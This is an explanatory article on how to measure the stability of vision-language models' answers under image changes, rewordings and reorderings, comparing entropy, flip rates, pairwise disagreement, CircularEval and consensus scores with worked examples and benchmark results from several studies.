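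Short answers can be compared by recording only whether each reply matches the reference. This handles spelling differences if the reference lists the accepted forms, but, like accuracy, it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. On 181 MultiModalQA questions, Paruchuri and colleagues compared this method with using a language model to judge whether the replies meant the same thing. For two Gemini models, the share of examples with a flip was 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher with the judge. Changes between wrong answers probably explain part of that gap, though the judge's mistakes could explain some too.

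## Measures of spread for one example

Once each reply has been assigned an answer, an example has one answer for the original input and one for each variant. With a four-option question and nine variants, a model might answer A seven times, B twice, C once and D never. Below, n is the total number of answers (here 10), nₐ is the number of times the model gave answer a, and pₐ = nₐ/n is that answer's share, so A's share is 0.7.

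### Answer entropy

Rosenfeld and colleagues measure spread with the Shannon entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ, summed over the answers the model gave

The quantity −log pₐ is small for a common answer and large for a rare one, and entropy is its average over the list. With natural logarithms, the example gives

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80 nats

With base-2 logarithms, the same list has an entropy of 1.16 bits. The published formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so a reader comparing entropies from two papers needs to check the units.

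In the 7-2-1 split, B and C make up 30% of the answers but contribute 69% of the entropy. Entropy therefore rises steeply as soon as the answers stop being unanimous. Nine As and one B give 0.33 nats, about 40% of the value for the 7-2-1 split, where three of the ten answers differ from A.

The shares also depend on which variants the researchers chose to make. Rosenfeld and colleagues' 27 image variants include eight shifts but only two rotations. If a model switches from A to B on both rotations and on nothing else, the entropy over its 28 answers is 0.26 nats. If it switches on all eight shifts instead, the entropy is 0.60 nats. In both cases the model changes its answer every time for one kind of perturbation, and the entropy is higher for shifts only because there are more of them. Computing the entropy separately for each perturbation family avoids this.

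### The zero-entropy test

Entropy is zero only when all the answers are the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues call an example visually stable if the entropy is zero over the original and its image variants, textually stable if it is zero over the original and its question variants, and jointly stable if it is zero over both sets together.

Each set has to include the original. If the model answers C to the original and A to all nine variants, the entropy of the nine variants' answers is zero, even though all nine are flips. Including the original makes the split 9-1, so the example correctly fails.

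Including the original also allows joint stability to be computed without additional runs, because if every image variant and every rewording gives the original answer, they all match each other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was stable on 67% of NaturalBench examples under rewordings alone and on 55% under both kinds of change. Joint stability does not cover a shifted image paired with a reworded question, because each variant changes only one of the two. With 27 image variants and ten rewordings, the joint test compares 38 answers, including the original, and leaves 270 combinations untested.

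The test is easy to interpret and does not depend on the base of the logarithm, but it treats one flip the same as nine. This makes it sensitive to mistakes in the earlier steps. An example can count as unstable just because one rewording accidentally changed the question or the extraction rule parsed one reply incorrectly.

### Flip rate, and which answer came first

The flip rate of one example is the share of its variants whose answer differs from the original answer:

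flip rate = (number of variants j with yⱼ ≠ y₀) / (n − 1)

Here y₀ is the answer to the original and yⱼ is the answer to variant j. In the 7-2-1 example, the result depends on which of the ten answers belongs to the original:

| Answer to the original | Answers to the nine variants | Flip rate | Entropy of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 A, 2 B, 1 C | 3/9 | 0.80 nats |
| B | 7 A, 1 B, 1 C | 8/9 | 0.80 nats |
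| C | 7 A, 2 B | 9/9 | 0.80 nats |

The flip rate is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer the model has already given, since an answer of C that no variant reproduces is a bad sign. Entropy may be more useful for learning which questions are hard for a model, because the original framing of a photograph is usually as arbitrary as a framing four pixels to the left.

The flip rate does not show which answers replaced the original. If the original answer is A and three of nine variants produce a different answer, the rate is 3/9 whether those three answers are all B or are B, C and D.

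Counting the original example in the denominator understates the share of changed answers, because the original can't differ from itself. For example, 3/9 would become 3/10. Rosenfeld and colleagues include the original in their sets of variants, but their results suggest that they leave it out of the denominator. Plain scaling has only one variant, and they report that for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it changed 8% of answers and affected 8% of images. Counting the originals would have halved the share of changed answers to about 4%.

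### Top share and pairwise disagreement

The top share is the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one:

top share = max nₐ / n = 7/10

This measure does not depend on which answer belongs to the original, and it leads naturally to a majority vote. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses such votes to train text models to be more consistent. The most common answer becomes the training label only if it has more than half the votes, so the method would accept our example with its seven As and skip one that split evenly. In the paper's tests on eleven text datasets, 93.9% of examples had such a majority.

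For consistency itself, Hejabi and colleagues report pairwise agreement:

agreement = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two different inputs, picked at random from the list, get the same answer. For the 7-2-1 split, it is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or 22/45. Pairwise disagreement is the remaining 23/45, about 0.51. Counting the mismatched pairs directly gives the same result, since 14 of the 45 pairs have an A and a B, 7 have an A and a C, and 2 have a B and a C.

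Pairwise disagreement is also the flip rate averaged over every choice of original. For the ten inputs, the flip rate is 3/9 for seven choices of original, 8/9 for two and 9/9 for one, so the average is 23/45. Pairwise disagreement therefore suits cases where no version of the input is more "original" than the others, such as several equally natural wordings of a question.

The measures don't always agree on which of two examples is less stable:

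| Split of ten answers | Entropy (nats) | Top share | Pairwise disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 7-3 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 7-2-1 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 7-1-1-1 | 0.94 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 5-5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

A 7-2-1 split is less stable than a 5-5 split by entropy, but more stable by top share and pairwise disagreement. Entropy gives more weight to the number of different answers, while the other two give more weight to how dominant the leading answer is. Top share is the same for all three splits in which A has seven votes. I expect most users to care more about an even split between two answers than about a clear favourite with a few votes for other answers, which counts against ranking examples by entropy alone.

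### Questions with different numbers of options

Entropy is highest when answers are split evenly, reaching log k for k options, which is 0.69 nats (1 bit) for a yes/no question and 1.39 nats (2 bits) for a question with four options. An entropy of 0.69 nats therefore means an even split on a yes/no question but is only half the maximum with four options. The maximum pairwise disagreement also depends on the number of options. With ten answers, it is 25/45 for a yes/no question and 37/45 for a question with four options.

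The normalised entropy of Errica and colleagues, which they call sensitivity, corrects for this:

S = H / ln C, where C is the number of classes

For the 7-2-1 split with four options, this gives 0.80/1.39, or 0.58.

The correction also makes the score for the same behaviour depend on the number of possible answers. A model that alternates evenly between two answers scores 1 on a yes/no question, 0.5 with four options and 0.26 with fourteen. With a simple prompt, Errica and colleagues report an average sensitivity for Llama 3 of 0.157 on RTE, a text task with two classes, and 0.018 on DBPedia, which has fourteen. The first value is nearly nine times the second, but much of that gap comes from dividing by ln C. Multiplying by ln C to recover the entropies gives 0.109 and 0.048 nats, a ratio of just over two.

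Their definition also differs from answer entropy in that it averages the model's class probabilities over all wordings of the prompt, then computes the entropy of that average. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 under every wording. Its most probable answer never changes, so its answer entropy is zero. The averaged probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, which give a sensitivity of 0.97, nearly the maximum for two classes. Used this way, the formula mixes instability with ordinary uncertainty about a fixed input.

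Errica and colleagues largely avoid this. They use 30 wordings, including the original, and set the sampling temperature to zero, so each wording contributes close to a single vote. Sensitivity is then almost the same as normalised answer entropy. Anyone who applies the formula to token probabilities is measuring a different quantity and should state that in their report.

Measures that count only final answers also miss shifts in probability, even large ones, that don't change the top answer. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) compares how much a model's log-probabilities vary under perturbation with how often its top answer changes. Where the variation was below 0.5 nats, the top answer changed only 1% to 3% of the time. Between 0.5 and 6 nats, how often it changed rose roughly in line with the variation, and above 6 nats it rose sharply.

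### A model that always says yes

A model that always answers yes gets a perfect result on every measure so far: zero entropy, no flips, a top share of 1 and no pairwise disagreement. On NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different correct answers, it would still get half of the yes/no questions wrong.

Hejabi and colleagues warn about this kind of collapse and report F1, a standard performance score, alongside agreement. Before any consistency training, the text model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had similar average agreement on two tests but very different F1 scores. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement was 85% and F1 was 11 out of 100. On COPA, which tests everyday cause and effect, agreement was 82% and F1 was 82. A strong preference for one label would produce the high agreement and low F1 seen on WiC.

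One possible correction is Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average pairwise agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the model picked labels at random with the same overall frequencies. For a model that always answers yes, both are 1 and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined, so the model no longer gets a perfect score. But kappa can be low even when agreement is high. If a model answers yes 95% of the time, Pₑ is 0.905, and an agreement of 0.95 gives a kappa of only 0.47. Hejabi and colleagues leave kappa out for this reason. Kappa also describes a whole set of examples, since the label frequencies come from all of them.

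Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, report several measures for the same text-only data. They gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. At least four of the five answers agreed on 75.9% of the dilemmas, pairwise agreement was 81%, and kappa was 0.56. Agreement rises when only three of the five answers have to match. But with two options, at least three of five usable answers always match, so that threshold can only detect refusals and other unusable replies.

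Dilemmas like these have no agreed correct answer, so a measure that needs no reference answer suits them. When there is a correct answer, such a measure doesn't show whether the model is right. The 7-2-1 split has the same entropy whether A is correct and the model is usually right, or D is correct and the model is always wrong. Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. A model that counts four apples on nine inputs and three on the tenth has the same entropy as one that counts four on nine and forty on the tenth.

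### CircularEval

Other scores combine stability with correctness. In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced CircularEval, a score of this kind for multiple-choice questions about images. The model receives a question with N options N times, with the options rotated by one place each time so that every option appears once in every position. It gets credit only if all N answers are correct, so the test can stop at the first wrong answer.

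Their illustration asks how many apples are in a picture that shows four:

| Pass | Options A to D | Model's letter | Answer | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | A | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | D | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | B | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | B | 4 | Yes |

The answers split 3-1, with an entropy of 0.56 nats and a flip rate of 1/3. CircularEval gives this example no credit, the same score as if the model had been wrong all four times. An example earns credit only if the model's answer is stable under rotation, but it can earn none because the answers are unstable or because they are consistently wrong.

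Under this rule, random guessing on a four-option question succeeds once in 256 attempts on average, compared with 25% of the time in a single pass. A model that always picks B is right in only one of the four passes, so it gets no credit. However, rotation only penalizes a preference for a position. A model that always chooses the option reading "yes", wherever it appears, still gets full credit on every question whose answer is yes.

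Liu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and most scores fell considerably. OpenFlamingo v2 dropped from 36.7% with a single pass to 2.6%, GPT-4V lost 10.8 percentage points, and the most robust model, InternLM-XComposer2, lost 4.7. If the single pass uses the original order, each drop is the share of questions that the model first answered correctly but got wrong in at least one rotation. The share of unstable examples is at least this large, because the drop leaves out questions where the model's first answer was wrong and later changed.

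Refusals account for a little of this. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of passes, mostly when asked to identify celebrities, and one refusal is enough to fail a question. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4V's score on their test set would have risen from 74.3% to at most 76.2% if it had answered all of those questions correctly.

CircularEval becomes stricter as the number of options grows. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right on each pass, it passes 81% of two-option questions, 66% of four-option questions and 48% of seven-option questions. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on understanding manga, has tasks with up to seven options. For questions with more than four, it adds a score called Ensemble Accuracy, which gives credit if the most common answer is correct and no other answer ties with it. The apples example would get credit under this rule.

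*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes CircularEval, which it calls hard-circular, from a soft version that treats each rotation as a separate question. The apple question scores 0 on the hard version and 3/4 on the soft one. Across a benchmark, the soft score can exceed ordinary single-pass accuracy because questions with more options count more times in the average, and some of them are easy.

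The same study finds that single-pass and hard-circular scores rank models in broadly the same order, and concludes that a single pass is enough for a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues argue for CircularEval because it widens the gaps between models. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 beat the 7-billion one by 2.1 points with a single pass and by 4.7 with CircularEval. These findings are compatible, because gaps can widen without changing the ranking. But even if a single pass ranks models correctly, it can't show which questions a model gets right only when the answer options are in a favourable order.

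*Learning from Another Angle* (2026) and *OnceSelect* (2026) still score MMBench with CircularEval, and *OnceSelect* warns against comparing these scores with scores from a single option order.

### The consensus score and class consistency

Four years before MMBench, Shah and colleagues had proposed a less rigid score for their human-written rewordings, in the dataset VQA-Rephrasings. Their consensus score looks at every possible group of k wordings of a question and counts the groups in which the model answers all k correctly:

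CS(k) = (groups of k with every answer correct) / (all groups of k)

If A is the correct answer in the 7-2-1 example, CS(1) is 7/10, CS(2) is 21/45, CS(3) is 35/120, and CS(10) is zero. The score gets stricter as k increases. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and when k equals the number of wordings, it is 1 if every answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

CS(2) counts one pair fewer than the pairwise agreement of 22/45, because it excludes the two Bs, which agree but are wrong. If C is correct instead, CS(2) falls to zero while pairwise agreement doesn't change.

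MUTAN, a model of that period, scored 56.7% at k = 1 and 32.8% at k = 4, where a model must answer the original question and all three rewordings correctly. Pythia, which won a 2018 visual question answering competition, scored 39.5% at k = 4.

The consensus score counts an answer as correct if it earns any credit under the dataset's accuracy measure, which compares it with answers from several people. The model's answers therefore don't have to match each other, despite the score's name. If some people wrote "couch" and others "sofa", a model could switch between the two and still get full marks, although an exact comparison of its answers would count the switch as a flip.

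Errica and colleagues use the word "consistency" for something else again. They take two examples with the same correct class and compare the model's averaged class probabilities for each:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summed over the classes c

If one example splits 7-2-1 and another splits 4-5-1, the differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so consistency is 0.7. A low value means that rewording the prompt affects similar examples in different ways, which Errica and colleagues take as a sign that the model, not the prompt, may be at fault. The comparison only works if a class means the same thing in every example, as "person" does in a text-classification task. This isn't true of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice benchmark.

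### Which measure answers which question

The values below are for the 7-2-1 split with four options and, where a score needs a correct answer, assume that it is A.

| Question | Measure | Value | Needs the correct answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the answer ever change? | Zero-entropy test | Unstable | No |
| How widely do the answers spread? | Answer entropy | 0.80 nats (1.16 bits) | No |
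| How close is the spread to the maximum for this number of options? | Normalised entropy (sensitivity) | 0.58 | No |
| How often does a variant change the answer the model first gave? | Flip rate | 3/9 if that answer was A, 8/9 if B, 9/9 if C | No |
| How dominant is the most common answer? | Top share | 0.7 | No |
| How often do two randomly chosen versions get different answers? | Pairwise disagreement | 23/45 | No |
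| How often are k randomly chosen versions all answered correctly? | Consensus score | 7/10 for k = 1, 21/45 for k = 2 | Yes |
| Is the most common answer correct? | Ensemble Accuracy rule | Credit | Yes |
| Is the model right every time? | All-correct rule, as in CircularEval | No credit | Yes |

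## From single examples to benchmark figures

The number of variants affects every measure of spread, and benchmark figures even more. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' design, an example has 11 answers when the wording varies and 28 when the image varies. If one answer differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.30 nats with 11 answers but only 0.15 with 28. So one badly written rewording raises an example's entropy twice as much as one odd image variant. This matters when a chart shows both kinds of entropy on the same axis, as one of theirs does.

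### How many variants are enough

The zero-entropy test gets harder to pass with every added variant. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of flipping the model's answer, the test detects the instability 23% of the time with five variants, 40% with ten and 75% with 27.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models four labelled portraits, asked them to judge whether other portraits were real or AI-generated, and repeated the test with different labelled portraits. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 11.4% of the portraits between two passes, and at least once on 31.0% over six passes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6.8% and 14.8%. The models and the task were the same, so most of the increase comes from running more passes.

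Passing a test with many variants is weak evidence of stability. Suppose the variants are independent random draws from all the harmless changes an image could undergo, and each has a probability p of flipping the answer. The answer stays the same across 27 draws with probability (1 − p)²⁷, which is 5% when p is about 0.105. Seeing no flips in 27 draws therefore only rules out flip probabilities above about 10.5%, with 95% confidence. With ten draws the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 draws.

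Rosenfeld and colleagues used a fixed set of 27 image variants, not a random sample. Neighbouring shifts produce similar images, and if the model tends to treat them alike, testing both adds little information beyond testing one. The 10.5% limit therefore does not apply to their test.

Estimating entropy from few answers also makes it too low on average. If a model would answer yes to half of all possible variants and no to the other half, its true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two collected answers would agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, giving 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. The average rises to 0.60 with six answers and 0.67 with 28. A standard correction adds (k − 1)/(2n) nats, where k is the number of answers the model might give and n is the number collected. The correction helps when averaging entropy over a benchmark, but it gives a nonzero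 value even to an example whose answers all agree, so the zero-entropy test has to use the uncorrected value.

Researchers weigh these problems against the computation needed to run the model. Paruchuri and colleagues chose six orderings for Facet-Probe after a comparison on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, where three orderings found most of the flips with half the computation. For a very unstable example, where the model's answers to random orderings split evenly between two options, three orderings reveal a disagreement 75% of the time and six reveal one 97% of the time. But if the model gives its usual answer under 90% of orderings, three reveal the instability only 27% of the time, and six reveal it less than half the time.

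Errica and colleagues used 30 wordings because using more made no significant difference to their results. Those results were mostly averages over text datasets with 250 to 2,490 examples. An average over that many examples can be stable while the values for individual examples are still noisy, so 30 wordings may be enough for comparing models but too few for deciding which questions are fragile.

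### Two rates for a benchmark

Two rates summarise flips over a whole benchmark:

flip rate = (variants whose answer differs from the original answer) / (all variants)

any-flip rate = (examples with at least one flip) / (all examples)

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the first "average instability" and the second "instability". Wani and colleagues call them "instance flip rate" and "image vulnerability". Paruchuri and colleagues use "flip rate" for the any-flip rate, which they compute over six orderings, treating none as the original. They report in their abstract that the best model flips on 13.4% of "trials", but their formula counts examples. Anyone who reads 13.4% as a share of individual runs will think the model is much less stable than it is.

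The two rates can differ widely. On NaturalBench, image changes gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a flip rate of 7% and an any-flip rate of 36%. A flip rate of 7% over 27 variants is compatible with almost any any-flip rate. If the affected examples flipped on every variant, only 7% of examples would be affected. If the flips were spread as thinly as possible, every example would have at least one. And if every variant of every example had the same independent 7% chance of flipping, the any-flip rate would be

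1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 0.86

The actual rate is 36%, far below 86%, so a minority of examples account for all the flips. On average, these examples flip on about a fifth of their variants (7% divided by 36%), or roughly five of the 27. The overall average of 7% therefore describes few examples well, since 64% never flip and the rest flip at nearly three times that rate.

The perturbation families also tend to flip the same examples, so if the answer to an image changes under a shift, it is more likely to change under padding or rotation too. For this model, the any-flip rates of the six families range from 8% to 25%. If flips were independent across families, about 64% of examples would flip under at least one family, but only 36% do.

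Reporting only one rate can hide a difference between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has nearly the same any-flip rate on DocVQA (37%) and TextVQA (38%), but its flip rate is 7% on DocVQA and 12% on TextVQA. Examples that flip at all do so, on average, on about a fifth of their variants on DocVQA and nearly a third on TextVQA.

Comparing the flip rate with the any-flip rate can also reveal a possible counting problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that rotation changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on NaturalBench and affected 17% of images. With two rotations per image, an 8% flip rate allows an any-flip rate of at most about 17%, so almost no image could have flipped under both rotations. That would be strange, since fragile examples flip repeatedly under other changes. In Wani and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-2B, the rates are 12.2% and 16.6%, so an affected image flips on about 1.5 of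 its two rotations. Rosenfeld and colleagues' figures would imply about 1.4 if their average also counted an unrotated copy of each image, but they don't mention such a copy, so this is only a guess.

### Adjusting for the number of variants

If a researcher has kept every answer, the any-flip rate for a smaller number of variants requires no new runs. For an example that flipped on f of its m variants, the probability that k variants picked at random include at least one flip is

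1 − C(m − f, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An example that flips on five of 27 variants has a 75% chance of flipping at least once if we pick only six. If every unstable NaturalBench example were like this, using six variants would lower Qwen2.5-VL-7B's any-flip rate from 36% to about 27%. The true figure would be lower still, because some examples flip on only one or two variants and six variants would usually miss them.

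This adjusts for the number of variants, so a test that uses 27 can be compared with one that uses six, but it does not adjust for differences in the kinds of variant.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is itself a sample of possible questions, so both rates have a margin of error. For the any-flip rate r over N independent examples, the standard error is

√(r(1 − r) / N)

Wani and colleagues checked this by repeating their SEED-Bench experiment on four separate random subsets of 3,500 images. The any-flip rate varied between subsets with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. The formula also gives 0.8 points for their any-flip rate of 37.6%.

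Smaller tests are much less precise. Paruchuri and colleagues resampled their examples to estimate 95% intervals, and found margins of about 8 percentage points with 150 examples and 12 to 15 points with 50. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only the first 560 NaturalBench images. Shifts affected 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini, each with a margin of about three points, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is more stable.

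Adding variants does not substitute for adding examples. The 560 images have 15,120 variants, and treating these as independent would give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points for a flip rate of 7%. But flips cluster within examples. If 36% of examples flip on a fifth of their variants and the rest never flip, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and it increases if the unstable examples differ in how often they flip. Resampling whole examples, each with all its variants, accounts for this clustering. NaturalBench also pairs each question with two images, so its examples are not fully independent either.

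### Results for image changes

The table below gives Rosenfeld and colleagues' any-flip rates on NaturalBench, in percent, and the number of variants in each family. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash columns cover only the first 560 images, and both models have since been superseded.

| Family | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision | InternVL | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
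| Shift (8) | 17 | 24 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Padding or cropping (8) | 17 | 21 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Scaling (1) | 8 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Padded scaling (2) | 9 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Rotation (2) | 17 | 30 | 14 | 27 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Text overlay (6) | 25 | 28 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 92 | 41 |
| Any of the 27 | 36 | 52 | 23 | 36 | 32 | 93 | 49 |

Scaling looks like the mildest change largely because it has only one variant. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the flip rate is between 6% and 9% in every family, so one scaled copy is about as likely to change the answer as one shifted copy. Rotation has the highest flip rate for some of the other models, at 16% for Phi-3.5-Vision, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 12% for InternVL. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this may be because most training images are upright.

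GPT-4o's flip rate is 14% over all 27 variants, but the family rates imply that it is 8% over the 21 variants without text, which is close to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate.

On SEED-Bench, Rosenfeld and colleagues also broke down Qwen2.5-VL-7B's any-flip rate by type of question (in percent):

| Question type | Shift | Padding or cropping | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text understanding | 31 | 35 | 19 |
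| Instance counting | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Instance location | 26 | 23 | 18 |
| Spatial relation | 23 | 26 | 16 |
| Instance attributes | 22 | 21 | 13 |
| Instance identity | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Instance interaction | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Visual reasoning | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Scene understanding | 14 | 14 | 9 |

Questions about reading and counting are about twice as fragile under shifts as questions about the whole scene. Some of this difference may come from the variants themselves, since a circular shift can split an object and make a count ambiguous, and cropping can remove the end of a word. A kitchen is still recognizable as a kitchen after either change. But most objects are not at the edge of the picture, so this probably explains only part of the difference.

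The breakdown also shows how the choice of average affects a benchmark figure. Text overlays affect 16% of SEED-Bench images in one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' tables and 20% in another. The 20% figure gives equal weight to each of the nine question types, including text understanding, where overlays affect 58% of images. The 16% figure appears to average over all images, which would make it lower if few questions are about text.

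Wani and colleagues used nearly the same image changes on SEED-Bench, but scored the options by probability. They found a flip rate of 7.9% and an any-flip rate of 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Affected examples therefore flipped on about a fifth of their variants, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for a different model and benchmark. Shifts affected 16.8% of images, padding and cropping 16.9%, rotation 16.6%, and overlays with a written instruction 23.9%.

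It isn't entirely clear how many variants the 37.6% covers. Each image has 21 variants without text and three with a written instruction, and this total of 24 matches Wani and colleagues' count of right and wrong answers for this model. But the flip rates of the separate families average to 7.9% only if we also include the three overlays with random characters and the three empty boxes, which makes 30.

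Across the eight models tested on SEED-Bench, the any-flip rate ranged from 19.9% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, whose accuracy was only 33%, to 67.1% for Gemma-3-12B, which was run on 1,000 examples. Qwen3-VL-2B's any-flip rate was higher on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions that may include several images, than on SEED-Bench, reaching 45.3%. Each MMMU variant applied the same change to all the images in a question, so the increase could come from the harder questions, the larger change, or both.

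### Results for reordering

Paruchuri and colleagues ran Facet-Probe on 18 models as they were available in May 2026. The any-flip rates over six orderings, in percent, include these:

| Model | Options | Evidence passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed text and images | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
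| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| All 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

No model was stable throughout. The best, Gemini-Pro 3.1, averaged 13.4%, and the means for the five families ranged from 24% for images to 50% for mixed text and images. A language model judged whether answers in the mixed family were equivalent, so the mixed column also includes the judge's mistakes. Paruchuri and colleagues also repeatedly ran some unchanged inputs on the two Gemini models, and some answers still changed.

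Three of the five columns in the overall mean (options, evidence passages and ranked documents) come from text-only benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and HotpotQA, so the mean reflects how the models handle text more than how they handle images. Gemini-Pro 3.1 averages 13.4% overall, but its two columns that involve images are 10% and 25%.

The image column may also depend on very few examples. Paruchuri and colleagues give each benchmark within a family equal weight in the average. If they did so for the two image benchmarks, each of the 18 Mantis-Eval examples that passed their screen for position references would account for 2.8 percentage points of the column.

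### Newer models, and why the figures can't be ranked together

Kim and colleagues tested models released in July 2026 as well as older ones. The 19 models changed their answer at least once over six passes on an average of 25.7% of portraits. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, 11.4%, and GPT-5.6 Terra had one of the highest, 36.7%. The average falls to 24.7% if changes involving an unreadable reply are excluded, leaving only switches between "real" and "AI".

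New labelled portraits are a different kind of perturbation from a shifted image. They leave the portrait being judged and its correct answer unchanged, but they give the model different information about what AI-generated faces look like, so a changed answer may be a reasonable response to better or worse guidance. Claude Fable 5's 11.4% therefore doesn't show that it is more stable than Gemini-Pro 3.1, whose figure on Facet-Probe is 13.4%.

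Comparing the same two model lines across three studies makes the problem concrete. Jung and colleagues varied the exposure of each image, Paruchuri and colleagues varied the order of the input, and Kim and colleagues varied the labelled portraits. All the figures are any-flip rates:

| What varied | Inputs compared | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | The original and 15 variants | 9.6% | 21.7% (version 4.8) |
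| Order, mean of five families | 6 orderings | 19% | 17% (version 4.7) |
| Labelled portraits | 6 passes | 31.0% | 14.8% (version 4.8) |

GPT-5.5 looks more than twice as stable as Claude Opus 4.8 in the first study and less than half as stable in the third. GPT-5.5's instability rate is also lowest in the study with the most variants, although more variants alone would raise it. The first study used questions that need several steps of reasoning, while the third asked for a single judgment about a face.

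Part of Claude Opus 4.8's stability on the portraits probably comes from a fixed tendency to answer "AI". It gave that answer 86.9% of the time on Kim and colleagues' standard pass, including for most of the real photographs, and a model that favours one answer so heavily has less room to flip. GPT-5.5's answers differed on 9.1% of portraits even between two passes with identical prompts, compared with 11.4% when the labelled portraits changed, so much of its 31.0% may have nothing to do with the labelled portraits.

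Even the same type of perturbation can give very different figures. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports results from shuffling medical image sequences with three random seeds. On one type of sequence, MedGemma-27B had a mean flip rate of 52.6%, and 57.8% with the worst seed. On Facet-Probe, a model of the same family and size changed its answer on only 19% of examples across six image orders. More orderings should reveal more flips, so the difference must come from something else, such as the questions, the number of images or how each study ran the model.

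The flip rate also depends on the seed used to shuffle the images. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the mean flip rate on those sequences was 22.2%, with a spread of 5.1 percentage points between seeds. Two studies that each shuffle the same images once could therefore report noticeably different rates for the same model.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) shows that how robust a model appears depends heavily on which image changes a test includes. It applied 133 settings of noise, blur, colour changes, distortion and other edits to MMBench images. Some of these corruptions are severe, and the paper measures lost accuracy rather than flips, so its results are not stability figures. For Qwen3-VL-8B, about three-quarters of the 42 mildest corruptions lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while the worst of them lowered it by 8.3. Averaged over nine models, severe darkening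 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while a light "glass blur", which looks much less drastic, lowered it by 8.1. The same model could therefore look robust in a test made mostly of brightness changes and fragile in one made mostly of blurs and distortions.

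## Whether a stable answer is more likely to be correct

Within one model, stable answers are correct more often than unstable ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, where its overall accuracy is 78.7%. They report the share of examples that pass each stability test and the accuracy on those examples. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

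| Stable under | Share of examples | Accuracy when stable | Accuracy when unstable | Share of all errors that are stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image changes | 71% | 88% | 56% | 40% |
| Rewordings | 67% | 85% | 66% | 47% |
| Translations | 61% | 87% | 66% | 37% |
| Image changes and rewordings | 55% | 89% | 66% | 28% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% | 18% |

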